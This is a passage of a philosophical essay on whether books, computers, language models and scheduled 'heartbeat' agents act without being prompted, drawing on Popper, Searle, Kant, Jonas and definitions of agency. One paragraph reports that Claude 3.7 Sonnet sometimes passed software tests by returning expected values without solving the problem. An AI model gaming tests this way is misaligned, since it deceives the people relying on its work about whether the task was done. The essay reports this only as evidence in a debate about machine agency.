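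Popper would probably not have objected, because he thought that contents affect people only through their minds. He discussed a remark by the mathematician Arend Heyting that L. E. J. Brouwer might never have invented choice sequences, part of his new theory of the continuum, if recursive functions had come first. Popper commented that recursive functions could have had this effect only if Brouwer himself had known about them. A treatise on them that he had never opened would not have stopped him. Popper also said that the third world has a strong "feed-back effect" on people, but by his own account this effect has to pass through somebody who understands.

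### Whether a capacity to be understood is something a book does

Someone who holds that books do nothing can therefore accept almost all of Popper's argument. If people could understand a book, the book has a capacity, and a thing can have a capacity without doing anything. A porcelain cup is fragile even while it stands unbroken in a cupboard for years. The same is true of Popper's own example, a nesting box in his garden. Birds ignored it for some years, until a few blue tits inspected it, started to build and soon gave up. The box was an opportunity the whole time, and whether it was a good one was an objective matter, but the tits did any building that took place.

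A defender of books might answer that some capacities are powers to act, such as acid's power to dissolve zinc. If a book's capacity were like that, the book would act whenever someone opened it.

The comparison with being corrosive is weak, because being understandable is more like being visible. An open page reflects light in a pattern, and by Alvarez and Hyman's broad definition of acting, this may count as acting on the eye. But the page has the same effect on the eye of someone who cannot read. The process that turns the pattern into an understanding of logarithms happens in the reader, and the page does not change.

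The objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from Popper's argument that books act, but Popper did not conclude this. His claim was about what books contain. It does undermine one common reason for the everyday view that books do nothing without a reader, which is that a book has no content until a reader supplies it. The logarithm that no one has looked at is a counterexample. Books still do nothing, but the explanation has to be that nothing in a book moves anything else, and this would not apply to a book whose contents could be made to run.

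### A book that records a brain

Using the logarithm tables requires knowing what a logarithm is, but philosophers have also imagined a book whose reader would need to understand much less. Hofstadter and Dennett's anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) includes a dialogue by Hofstadter, "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", about a book that records Einstein's brain and from which a reader can compute the answers to questions by hand. If a reader asks about quantum mechanics, follows the rules through an enormous calculation, and writes down a sentence of the kind Einstein would have spoken, it is not obvious who has answered.

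The book that records Einstein's brain is one candidate for the source of the answer. If the reader replaces it with a record of Niels Bohr's brain and follows the same rules with the same care, the opinions about quantum mechanics change. Everything that makes the answer Einstein's rather than Bohr's comes from the book's entries, and the reader may know no physics. However, the book contains no reply to this particular question and would never produce one without a reader.

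The reader carries out every step of the calculation deliberately, and if the reader stops, so does the answer. But another careful reader would arrive at the same sentence, and neither would necessarily agree with it or even understand it, particularly if it were in a language they did not know. The man in Searle's Chinese room is in the same position. If asked whether the sentence expressed their own view, the reader might honestly reply that they had no idea and had only done the calculations.

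That leaves the whole process of the reader applying the rules to the entries. It depends on both the record and the work, and it is the first thing in the story that resembles what went on in Einstein's head, where no single part held the opinion and uttered it either. Critics of Searle similarly argued that the whole system understands Chinese although the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the entire rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a reader who had memorised Einstein's record could give one opinion on quantum mechanics in conversation and compute a different one, and happening in one head would not make them the same person's opinion.

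A better objection is that a process cannot answer anybody, just as a walk cannot take itself. If anything answers, it must be whatever goes through the process. Here that is an odd combination of a person, a set of rules and a pile of paper, which ceases to exist whenever the person goes home. Someone might reply that a chess game played by post also stops for days between moves and is still one game. That would show that the process is a single process despite the interruptions, but not that it is someone who can answer.

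The reader does the arithmetic, and the book's entries determine the answer. Whether there is also an Einstein who gives that answer depends on whether carrying out the right calculation is enough for having a mind, which Searle denied and many of his critics affirmed. The everyday claim about books still holds, because even this book does nothing on its own. But its reader, unlike Sartre's, only has to multiply and add, which a machine can do.

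### A language model on paper

Language models allow the thought experiment to be described in figures. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consists mainly of 175 billion stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Printed at a thousand numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, they would fill 350,000 volumes. A patient enough reader could use them to answer a typed question. The reader would convert the question's words into numbers, combine these with the printed numbers through 96 successive blocks of calculation, and get a probability for each possible next piece of text. The reader would then choose one at random according to these probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat the process.

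Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, estimated how long this would take for an essay of 1,750 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a summary of 250. They counted one operation per stored number for each token, which gives 2,000 × 175 billion, or 350 trillion, operations. They allowed ten seconds for each operation, which they treated as multiplying two five-digit numbers. They concluded that the work would take around 500 million years at 40 hours a week.

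The arithmetic is right to within rounding. At ten seconds each, 350 trillion operations take 3.5 × 10¹⁵ seconds, and a year of 52 forty-hour weeks contains 7,488,000 seconds, so the work would take about 467 million years. But the number of operations is probably too low. The usual count is two per stored number for each token, one to multiply by the number and one to add the product to a running total.

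| Operations per stored number and token | Total operations | Years at 40 hours a week | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 350 trillion | 467 million | 111 million |
| Two | 700 trillion | 935 million | 222 million |

The second row allows a little too much time for addition, which is quicker than multiplication, but ten seconds is very fast for a five-digit multiplication, and one of the two authors needed a few minutes. At three minutes each, the original 350 trillion operations would take about 8.4 billion years of working weeks. Shorter exchanges are not much more practical. Barandiaran and Almendros use the example "Elephants don't play", which they split into five tokens and which ChatGPT completes with "chess". On their assumptions, a reader would need nearly 1.2 million years to reach that one word.

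They take the numbers as a warning about thought experiments. Searle's man would need a few million lifetimes to produce his first symbol, and intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not be reliable at that scale. The warning seems right, but it applies to both sides. If nobody can picture the calculation, nobody can simply see whether it involves understanding. Slowness alone is no reason to deny that the paper version computes the same thing as the fast one.

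The size of the task weakens the case that the reader is the one who answers. Many of the multiplications within a block can be done in any order, so the work could be shared. If it divided perfectly, 467 million clerks could finish the summary in a year. Each would do about 750,000 multiplications without seeing the essay, and none of them could be said to have summarised it. Together they would have done the arithmetic, as Einstein's reader did alone.

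### What changes when the numbers are in a machine

The printed model and the running model can contain the same numbers and, given the same dice rolls, produce the same text. They differ in how a number affects the next step. On paper, the numeral 0.7 affects the next step only if somebody recognises it as a numeral, knows which number to multiply it by and decides to carry on. Clerks who had grown up with different numerals would see the same ink but would not know how to use it. In a computer, the stored number is a physical state, such as a pattern of electric charges, that helps determine which transistors conduct and therefore which voltages appear next. This happens whether or not anybody interprets the charges as a number.

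Barandiaran and Almendros describe GPT-3's stored numbers as remaining fixed while they act on a changing array of other numbers derived from the input. In Dretske's terms, the typed question is the triggering cause, and the training that set the stored numbers is a structuring cause. The printed model has the same training history, but when the question arrives, its numbers have no effect until a clerk uses them. In the running machine, the stored numbers help produce the result. Unlike the book, the machine therefore runs through internal steps, as a clock does.

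Searle's argument that symbols depend on an interpreter does not affect this difference, because the word "chess" can appear on the screen without a reader, even if it needs one to mean anything.

A record can do something only if it is connected to something its marks can affect, whether it is stored on paper or silicon. A file of model weights on a disconnected disk is as idle as the 350,000 volumes. Paper can also drive a mechanism, as when the holes in a player piano's punched roll determine which keys go down. If someone built a machine that turned the pages of the printed model, scanned the numerals and did the sums, the printed numbers would determine the next step too, with nobody reading them. The everyday claim is true of books because readers are normally the only things their marks can affect.

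In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) tries to extend Popper's idea of knowledge without a knower to software. He compares four media that can carry such knowledge: oral tradition, writing, the weights of language models, and code. One of his tests is whether the medium itself can do what the knowledge describes "without a human interpreter". Code passes this test, but writing and model weights fail it.

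His reason is that weights produce only text, and text affects the world only after a person reads it or something turns it into code. A program for calculating income tax calculates the tax, but a language model trained on a thousand bread recipes can write another recipe without making any bread. Whether a system does what its text describes is a stricter test than whether its stored numbers drive the next step. A running model can pass the second test and fail the first, because it produces each word of the recipe without an interpreter but does nothing that the recipe describes.

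The test also favors code more than it should. A program for calculating tax does nothing when printed in a textbook, because it needs a machine to run it, just as model weights do. Monperrus counts data files, such as lists of settings, as code even though they contain no instructions, because, he argues, they act through the programs that read them. Model weights are also data that a program reads. He could reply that a setting of thirty seconds makes a machine wait for thirty seconds, while a stored fact about bread only makes a machine write about bread. That difference is real, but it depends as much on what the machine is connected to as on the medium. When a model writes a program and another program runs it immediately, the text has an effect without anyone reading it.

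## The view that a machine can act without being prompted

Some people hold that machines need neither a user nor a reader. They cite computers that run overnight, software that starts a language model every half hour, and robots that roamed about in Bristol in the late 1940s. Whether these examples count depends largely on what "unprompted" means. A machine may run with no person present, produce something no person asked for, or start without any outside signal, and a machine that does one of these may not do the others.

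### How a computer works with nobody there

A computer keeps its program in memory as a numbered list of instructions, in the same form as its data. John von Neumann described this design in 1945, and a small machine at the University of Manchester first ran a program from electronic memory in 1948. The processor keeps the number of the next instruction in a small store called the program counter. It fetches that instruction, carries it out and advances the counter. Some instructions set the counter to a different number depending on an earlier result, so the program can repeat or skip steps.

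A clock with a quartz crystal drives this cycle. The crystal vibrates when it has power, and each pulse from the clock moves the processor's circuits on by a step. A 3-gigahertz processor gets 3 billion pulses a second.

A processor that only worked through its list of instructions would miss a key press unless the program kept checking for one. Engineers solved this with interrupts, which are signals that make the processor save its place, run a routine to handle the signal, and then return to what it was doing. Key presses, network messages, and a timer that the operating system sets all cause interrupts. If the timer goes off 250 times a second, a 3-gigahertz processor gets 12 million clock pulses between timer interrupts. At each interrupt, the operating system can check whether a waiting program is due to run.

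When no program has work to do, the operating system usually halts the processor until the next interrupt. The signal that restarts it comes from outside the processor, but often from a timer in the same computer.

Many programs run in the background, without a window or a user. On Unix systems, a background program called cron checks a table of times and commands every minute and starts any command that is due. For example, at two in the morning it can start a backup program that copies any files that have changed and then stops.

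So the premise that something outside a computer must start its activity is false of the computer as a whole at that hour, apart from its need for electricity. Someone who denies that computers act can accept this, because the backup copies whatever its instructions specify, and the person who wrote the table knew what it would do.

### How a language model runs

A language model has no clock, and once training ends it is a fixed mathematical function. A separate program runs it repeatedly to add one piece of text at a time, as the patient reader does with the printed GPT-3. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, imagine a model that continues "A cat is" with "an animal" 90% of the time and with "cute" 10% of the time. The program stops when it picks a marker that ends the reply or reaches a length limit.

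The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each calculated from everything before it. If a model has a 0.9 probability of writing "A cat is an animal" and then a 0.5 probability of producing the marker that ends the reply, the probability of exactly that reply is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

Using a language model does not change it, so the same text will produce the same next-word probabilities a year later. A chat program appears to remember a conversation because it sends the model the earlier messages again with each new one. Within a reply, however, each word the model produces becomes part of its input. By the end of a 300-word answer to a five-word question, the model has produced nearly all the text that determines the next word.

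A language model does nothing between calls, just as the square root function does nothing between calculations. On its own, then, a model never starts anything. But engineers build models into larger programs, and some of those programs start tasks without being prompted.

### Agent loops and heartbeats

OpenClaw is a program that people install on their own computers to run an AI agent, which they can talk to through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, when a message arrives, the program assembles a context and sends it to a language model. The context includes standing instructions, the conversation so far and information about the available tools. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model's output is either a reply or a request, in a fixed format, to run a particular tool with particular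 settings. The program intercepts the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

The loop continues until the model produces a final reply or the program stops it. By default, OpenClaw allows each attempt up to 48 hours. A person who asks why a website is slow might set off dozens of commands without typing or foreseeing any of them.

A message still has to start the loop, and a heartbeat supplies one on a timer. In the version that OpenClaw documented in April 2026, the software woke the agent every 30 minutes by default and sent a fixed text in place of a user's message, with instructions to read a checklist file if there was one, follow it strictly, and not take up old tasks from earlier chats. A sample checklist included a quick look through the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply with a code word, and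 the software discarded that reply so the owner saw nothing. If the checklist was empty, the software skipped the wake-up to save money. If the file was missing, the wake-up went ahead and "the model decides what to do".

An agent that wakes every half hour wakes 48 times a day. OpenClaw estimated that sending the full conversation history takes about 100,000 tokens each time, which comes to 4.8 million tokens a day. A fresh session with no history needs only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The history uses so many tokens because the model retains nothing between wake-ups. Any continuity the agent has is in files that the software keeps and resends.

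Later versions kept the timer but narrowed the instructions. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a default text meant to keep a new installation quiet, and leaves owners to schedule friendly check-ins or inbox reviews. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, heartbeats have since become ordinary scheduled jobs, like the entries in cron's table, and setup creates one "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same feature in other agent software, where a timer can wake an idle session as often as once a minute without a new message.

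The timer's text reaches the model in the same position as a person's message would, and the model's calculation depends on the words, not on who or what sent them. OpenClaw's *How automations work* says that the scheduler runs "not inside the model" but in the program around it. Whether a heartbeat agent starts itself therefore depends on whether "agent" means the model, which needs a prompt every time, or the whole installation, which includes the timer that supplies the prompt.

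### A question that nobody typed

A heartbeat still gives the model some words to respond to. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested what a chat model writes without any. In a chat model's input template, a marker opens the user's turn, the user's words follow, and another marker begins the model's turn. Xu and colleagues sent only the opening marker to Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and it wrote a question that a user might ask. They then sent the question back in the usual way, and the model answered it.

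Xu and colleagues repeated this until they had 4 million questions with answers. Using the smaller of two versions of the model, a server with four graphics processors generated 3 million questions in about an hour and a half, or more than 500 a second. Over half of the larger version's questions were requests for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics. When they trained another model on the results, it did about as well on some tasks as Meta's own chat model, so the questions and answers were not gibberish.

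This happens because the model continues whatever text it gets, and in its training a question always followed that marker. More surprisingly, the method works even with models whose later training did not score them on predicting the user's words. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models retain an implicit memory of what users tend to ask, but did not test this.

The subtitle of *Magpie* refers to prompting models "with nothing", which is a slight exaggeration, because the marker is an input and a script sent it millions of times. But the marker is the same every time and has no topic, so training and random choice must explain why one question is about nest-building and the next about algebra. In Dretske's terms, almost all of the content came from the structuring cause rather than the trigger.

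This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model only returns what its user put in, but weak evidence that the model wants to know anything. The model wrote a request for advice because people often ask for advice at that point in a conversation, and it would have done so whether or not anything was bothering it. Xu and colleagues found that in longer exchanges the smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

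### Machines that rest and machines that explore

Engineers had built machines that wait and machines that explore long before language models existed. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished his homeostat in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in that unit stepped to another of 25 settings, and it kept stepping until the magnets settled. Together, the four switches had 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the machine would search until it found settings that brought it back to rest.

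Once W. Ross Ashby's homeostat was at rest, it stayed there. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter gave it the mock-Latin name *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, and compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when somebody disturbs it.

Walter built machines of the opposite kind in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. His "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, were small three-wheeled robots with a light sensor, a touch contact and two valves that stood in for nerve cells. In the dark, the motors kept running and the sensor kept turning, so the tortoise wandered in loops and scanned the room. It moved towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. If it hit an obstacle, it pushed and turned until it was free. As its battery ran down, it became less sensitive to light, so the bright lamp in its hutch no longer drove it off and it went in to recharge. Walter called it *Machina speculatrix*,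 the exploring machine.

Somebody had to switch on a tortoise, but it then explored without any signal to do so. Outside signals only redirected movement that was already under way. This is about as clear a counterexample as a machine could provide to the premise that a machine's actions must be prompted from outside.

Yet the homeostat did better on William James's test of whether a thing reaches the same end by different means. It changed its own settings until one worked, whereas the tortoise's wiring never changed. Acting unprompted and pursuing an end flexibly therefore don't require each other. A chat model waits for outside input, as the homeostat did. A heartbeat agent also waits, but another part of the same system activates it every half hour.

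### Definitions on which such machines are agents

In the 1990s, companies began to sell programs that sorted mail or searched the web as "agents", and computer scientists tried to define the word. In *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties of an agent: it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own state; it communicates with people or other agents; it responds in good time to changes around it; and it takes the initiative to pursue goals. They also described a stronger notion that adds states such as belief and intention.

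In their 1996 paper *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and keeps sensing it and acting on it. Its actions serve an agenda of its own and influence its later perceptions. A payroll program fails this test because the payslips it prints do not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat passes, but if it does, a system's own agenda can be little more than one built into it.

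Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders began with an even broader definition of an agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). In a passage that van Lier quotes in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, they call a person named Jan an agent if he starts a change in his environment or has an effect on it, and add that by this standard "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake". They then narrowed the definition with three conditions. Interactivity means that the system and its environment affect each other. Autonomy means that the system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it. This is closer to "automatic", since a swinging pendulum does it. Adaptability means that the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

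Floridi and Sanders also held that the answer depends on which details an observer considers. For example, someone who watches only the moves of a program that learns noughts and crosses sees its rules of play change, but someone who reads the code sees that a fixed rule updates them.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chat model | Agent on a heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No: reacts, but does not communicate or take the initiative | Partly: communicates and reacts, but waits for messages | Yes, if following a standing instruction on a timer is initiative |
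| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, on their own view | Doubtful: stops between messages, like the payroll program | Yes, if an agenda from its owner can be its own |
| Floridi and Sanders | Doubtful: interacts, but follows one fixed rule | Partly: the weights stay fixed, though earlier messages change later replies | Yes, if rewriting its own notes changes its rules |

The heartbeat agent does best overall, but each test it passes has one condition that must be read generously. For Wooldridge and Jennings and for Franklin and Graesser, that condition concerns whose purposes the system serves, and having a timer does not determine that.

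Like Chai and Railton, some other philosophers would score agency on several dimensions. Theirs include how directly a system affects the world and whether it acts for reasons. A system can gain on one of these without gaining on the other, which the table does not show. Suppose an owner adds tools and a heartbeat to a chat model without changing its weights. The system now affects the world more directly and works for longer without help, but the model is no better at weighing reasons than before.

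### Whether learning makes a machine an agent

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that how a system learns matters more than what starts it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two methods. In supervised learning, a program adjusts itself to match examples labelled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow from what it does. Both kinds of program meet Dretske's criteria, because both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to. A program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whether it outputs "cat" or "dog", while a chess program's move changes the position it faces next. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement are agents and that those trained only by supervision are not.

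Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of different possible actions as the essential property of an agent. A thermostat lacks this ability, and so did Walter's robot tortoises, although they moved without being prompted.

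Language models are a mixed case for Butlin's test. Most of their training is predicting the next piece of existing text, which is close to supervised learning, and reinforcement learning comes later. If the reinforcement learning rewards single replies, Butlin's reason for calling the result an agent applies only weakly, because a reply has little effect on the next question in training. If it rewards completing long tasks with tools, the reason applies fully, because early commands change what later ones have to deal with. Two models that look alike to a user could therefore differ in whether they pass Butlin's test.

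Reinforcement can also produce behaviour that nobody requested. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a book that warns about AI, cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. The page argues that such systems are not mere tools. The example counts against Lovelace's claim that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. It is weaker evidence of a machine with goals of its own, because training had rewarded passing tests and the model found an easy way to pass them.

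Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, accepts that language models understand nothing but argues that they still act. On this view, people have built systems that can act successfully without being intelligent. Floridi contrasts ChatGPT with a sea wave, which affects the world but cannot learn to improve its effect. His position lets anyone who believes that machines act set aside Searle's argument about understanding. The appeal to learning is its weak point, because ChatGPT's weights do not change while it answers. During a conversation, it differs from the wave mainly in having learned earlier.

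The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made a similar argument to a much larger audience. In *Nexus* (2024) and in many talks, he contrasts AI with the printing press. A press could copy a book, but it could not write one or decide which book to print. AI can do both, he says, so it is an agent and not a tool. One of his main examples is the software that chose which posts to promote on Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. Managers had given it the goal of keeping users engaged, and it learned that promoting outrage did this.

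Harari is right about the press, which prints only the type that a printer has set. But writing something new is an easy test to pass, since a machine that shuffled the type at random would also produce pages that no one had written. The Myanmar example is better because the software selected posts for their effects. However, it selected means to an end that managers had chosen, and Harari uses the word "decide" for choosing both means and ends.

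### Whether a person is always part of the act

Floridi also says that people who use ChatGPT must learn to write good prompts, check the results and correct them. Van Lier, of the University of Konstanz, uses this point against him, arguing that if a meaningful text requires all that from the user, the user and the model produce it together. Van Lier takes the idea of collaborative agency, in which a machine works under a person's supervision and authority, from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. On this view, the agent that writes the text is the pair, and the pair is not free of intelligence, because the human has to understand what makes a text meaningful.

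This is a good description of someone drafting a letter with a chatbot, but it fits unattended systems less well. The script that drove Llama-3-Instruct needed no one to write the questions or check each answer, and the results were good enough to train another model. Van Lier could fairly reply that the researchers were the human partners because they designed the procedure and judged the outcome, but nobody can supervise 500 questions a second the way a user supervises a letter. Similarly, an owner who is asleep while a heartbeat agent goes through the inbox has authority over the agent and can switch it off, but does not know what it is doing.

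Van Lier would call something an "agent" only if matters can be "up to" it, and asks whether a language model can choose not to respond. In the agent software OpenClaw, the model can return the code NO_REPLY during a scheduled check, and the software then sends nothing. After a direct request, OpenClaw does not accept the code and still requires an answer. The program therefore determines when the model may stay silent, and the model has to output text even for no message to be sent.

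In their later paper, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a test that an artificial system could pass without being alive or conscious. An agent's actions must depend on its history, the actions available to it and its environment, and must change all three in turn. The agent must also form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying the stone on other objects. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents. The closest case they found was a set of simulated villagers, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, whose plans depended on records of what had happened to each of them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought the villagers might count as agents inside the simulation, though Park and colleagues did not claim that they had genuine agency.

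A heartbeat agent meets more of these conditions than the systems van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discussed. It keeps notes, has tools and can change the inboxes and files it will read at the next wake-up. It is harder to tell whether it forms new goals, partly because the default instructions discourage it from looking for tasks in old conversations. An agent that stays quiet may just be following those instructions, so experiments that give agents no task are a better test.

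### Whether it matters that someone set the timer

The usual objection is that a heartbeat is only a delayed request, because somebody set the timer. This is factually correct. OpenClaw creates the first scheduled check when a person runs the setup, and that person can change or delete it.

The timer explains when the agent runs, but very little of what it does. If the owner changes the interval from 30 minutes to 31, the agent will do much the same things slightly later. If an airline cancels the owner's flight, the agent may do something quite different at the same minute, such as drafting a message to the airline. Its actions may also change if the owner switches to a different model.

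The agent's own earlier output can also contribute to later prompts. During a scheduled job, OpenClaw lets the agent rewrite the notes that will go into the next run. If a user keeps asking for the same thing, the agent may propose a regular schedule for it, but OpenClaw creates the schedule only after the user agrees. A finished command, such as a long download the agent started earlier, can also trigger the agent's next turn without a timer or a new message from a person.

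A critic can trace each of these chains back to a person who installed the software or sent the first message, but the objection then shifts from timers to the claim that nothing acts if its starting point came from outside. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reject that claim. They hold that every self-driven system gets its first goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature", and that an agent differs from other such systems in the goals it later forms.

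The objection is more convincing for some machines than for others. A person who schedules a backup decides in advance when it will run and what it will do, so it is natural to credit that person with the result. An owner who leaves an agent's heartbeat timer running with no checklist decides when the agent will run and very little else. What the agent does then depends on the model's training, its notes and whatever has arrived overnight. The owner can still say that the agent is there to serve the owner's purposes, and the way the timer works does not show that the agent has any others.

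## The view that only living things act from themselves

A software agent that runs on a timer may serve only its owner's purposes, whereas a frog catches flies for itself. Many philosophers trace this difference to life. A living thing has to keep making and repairing its own body, and on this view that work gives it purposes no artefact has. It matters little what starts the activity: a passing fly may prompt the frog to jump, but the frog still acts from itself because the meal keeps it alive.

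### Beds, trees and watches

Aristotle's *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, separates things that exist by nature from things that people make. Natural things have within them a source of change and rest, whether the change is movement, growth or alteration. A bed, considered as a bed, has no such source. It falls if someone drops it, but only because wood is heavy. Aristotle reports an earlier thinker, Antiphon, as saying that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Antiphon took this to show that a thing's real nature is its material. Aristotle thought that form had a better claim to be a thing's nature, since human beings come from human beings, although beds do not come from beds.

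A computer is a harder case than a bed because it changes while it runs. Aristotle could say that the crystal in its clock vibrates because it is quartz, and that engineers merely put quartz to use. He also allowed that some artefacts change themselves, but only in the way that a doctor may cure himself. The source of the cure is in the patient, but only because he happens to be a doctor too. A computer that repairs its own damaged files may be similar, since the repair program and the damaged files happen to be in the same machine.

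However, Aristotle counted earth, air, fire and water as natural too, because fire rises and earth falls without anyone's help (though later in the *Physics* he denied that they strictly move themselves). A lump of radium also changes from within, as a frog does, so an inner source of change is not unique to living things.

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant called something a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself", and gave a tree as an example. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It grows by turning raw material from outside into its own substance. Its parts also depend on one another to survive, since the tree makes the leaves and will die if it loses them repeatedly.

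In a watch, one wheel moves another and is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another wheel. The watch does not replace missing parts, repair itself or produce more watches. A watchmaker who had an idea of the whole made its parts. Kant concluded that a machine has only "moving power", while an organism also has "formative power".

Some artefacts now do things that Kant thought a watch could not. A set of disks in a data centre can rebuild the contents of a failed disk on a spare, and a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. But the spare disk came from a factory, and the worm makes none of the computers it spreads through. They restore or copy a pattern without making the material that carries it, whereas a tree does both. (A biological virus also depends on machinery it did not make, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.)

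Many people who cite Kant claim more than he did. He thought that people cannot make sense of an organism without treating it as having purposes, but he called this idea "regulative", meaning that it guides investigation without establishing that nature contains purposes. He described how a tree grows and maintains itself without saying that it acts, and he connected human freedom with reason, so it takes a further argument to get from self-repair to action.

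### Metabolism and need

Hans Jonas supplied that argument in the twentieth century. *Life at the Margins of Matter* (2026) describes his aim as restoring the distinction between organic and inorganic matter. In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he called life an organising form "which has itself for a goal" and which stays independent of matter by constantly changing the matter it consists of. According to EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, a summary of one of his books, he held that an organism's material parts are only its temporary contents. A frog, for example, turns much of its food into part of its own body, which an engine does not do with petrol.

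Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", which Dheur and Saupe examine in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*. An organism does not depend on any particular batch of matter, but it has to keep finding more or it will die. A stone, by contrast, remains a stone without doing anything. Because an organism has to do something to go on existing, things can go well or badly for it, and it has something to act for.

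A candle flame is an awkward case for Jonas. It keeps its shape while wax and air pass through it, and it goes out when either runs short, but few people would say that it acts. He could answer that a flame does not look for more wax or protect itself from a draught. That answer seems right, but it relies on how a thing deals with its surroundings, so metabolism alone is not enough for action.

Dheur and Saupe discuss an appendix in which Jonas also made exceptions of his own, excluding DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals from metabolism. Most nerve cells last a lifetime but keep replacing their proteins. If they were wholly outside metabolism, that would be a problem for his view, because animals use their nerve cells to act. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, criticises Jonas for applying the word "freedom" to organisms and for leaving out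 reproduction, which came first in Kant's account of the tree. The complaint about freedom is fair, since a bacterium cannot choose to fast, but Jonas's argument about need does not require the word.

### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this tradition into a definition. They reviewed earlier definitions from robotics and artificial intelligence and found that these shared the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. From this they derived the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and held that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

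Individuality means that a system itself, not an observer, determines where it ends and its surroundings begin. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues cite Jonas's remark that people give an artefact its identity. If an owner replaces a computer's processor and then its disk, the owner or an insurer decides whether it is still the same computer. But if every individual depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another, without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore conclude that some things must make themselves into individuals.

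Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered whether this means supplying the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They then considered whether changes in the system come first and predict changes around it. This also fails in some cases, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it go through nearly the same physical process after the first split second. They settled on the idea that an agent modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, they wrote:

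- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, since the change in each depends on both. The equation for p, one of the conditions in Q, breaks the symmetry because the system's own state changes p. When the diver's leg muscles contract, S changes, and the resulting change in p takes the diver from standing on rock to falling freely. The person who slips falls in the same way but did not cause the change in p.

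Normativity means that what a system does can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because they serve no goal. Having a standard is not enough by itself. When a cat warms her kitten, she meets the kitten's own need, but the warming is her action and not the kitten's.

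The standard example of an agent on this definition is a bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient. *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long thin filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, the bacterium swims fairly straight, and when some of them turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It detects only whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling over time, and it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Its runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away, so on average it moves up the gradient without needing a map.

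The bacterium's metabolism produces its components and the membrane that separates it from the water, which gives it individuality. It has normativity because its own makeup determines what is good or bad for it. Its metabolism needs sugar, and some other chemicals would destroy it. It meets the condition of interactional asymmetry because it changes how often it tumbles, and so how much sugar it encounters. A cell that merely lets a substance seep through its membrane may benefit just as much, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not count this as acting.

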